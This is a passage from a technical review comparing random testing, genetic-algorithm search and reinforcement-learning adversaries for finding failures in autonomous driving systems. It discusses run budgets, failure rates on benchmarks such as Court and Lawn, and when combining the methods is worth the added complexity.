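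With 500 scenarios in each of 60 generations, one search needs about 30,000 runs. These would take more than ten days in a detailed simulator at 30 seconds each, but Javanmardi and colleagues used a simple traffic model that made them practical. The search had only three parameters, so a grid with 31 values for each would need about the same number of runs. It would test entry times a third of a second apart and speeds 1 metre per second apart. The researchers compared their method only with niching by parameters, so they did not show that it beats such a grid, random testing or a combination with RL. They also chose the thresholds by repeated tuning, which adds to the test effort.

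Their method of preserving species could still be useful in a combined generator. Reserving a place for each event cluster would help DYNASTO's GA keep rare kinds of crash, but nobody has tested this combination.

### When a combination is worth its complexity

Most test campaigns should start with random testing. If a type of failure occurs in a proportion p of random runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 400 runs, this is at least 95% for any type that occurs more often than about once in 130 runs. Search is worth the effort when the important failures are rarer than that, and a GA can use the random runs as its first generation.

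A GA alone makes sense when the difficulty comes from something fixed before the run, such as a bend in the road or a marker among painted lines, and when near misses score differently from easy passes. It needs no training, so it also suits a single campaign. On Court, it found 5.18 failures per hour, compared with 3.41 for random generation. The Apollo results suggest that testers should check for this advantage over random generation rather than assume it.

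Learning is most useful when a failure depends on timing and the adversary has to react to the system under test. The task must also be small enough to learn within the budget. MORLOT's task was too large, and Giamattei and colleagues concluded that its learning was ineffective in the time available. In dense traffic, reacting to the system may add little, as in the tests of Apollo.

Once testers have a trained policy, using a GA adds little simulator time. GARL took 12 hours of training and 12 hours of testing, the same as running its policy in random scenes, but it found 82 failures on Court instead of 57, and 68 on Lawn instead of 54. In DYNASTO, the GA also found more failures than random starts did, but not significantly more clusters. A developer who needs many examples to retrain a driving policy would therefore benefit from the GA, while one who wants an example of each fault could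 use random starts and avoid the work of building and tuning a GA.

A small pilot is unlikely to measure failure rates precisely enough to choose between the methods. With 100 runs each, the 6.4-point difference in failure rate between GARL and its policy in random scenes on Court would have a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points. A pilot is more useful for checking whether a reacting adversary reveals a type of failure that random scenes have missed, since one clear example is enough.
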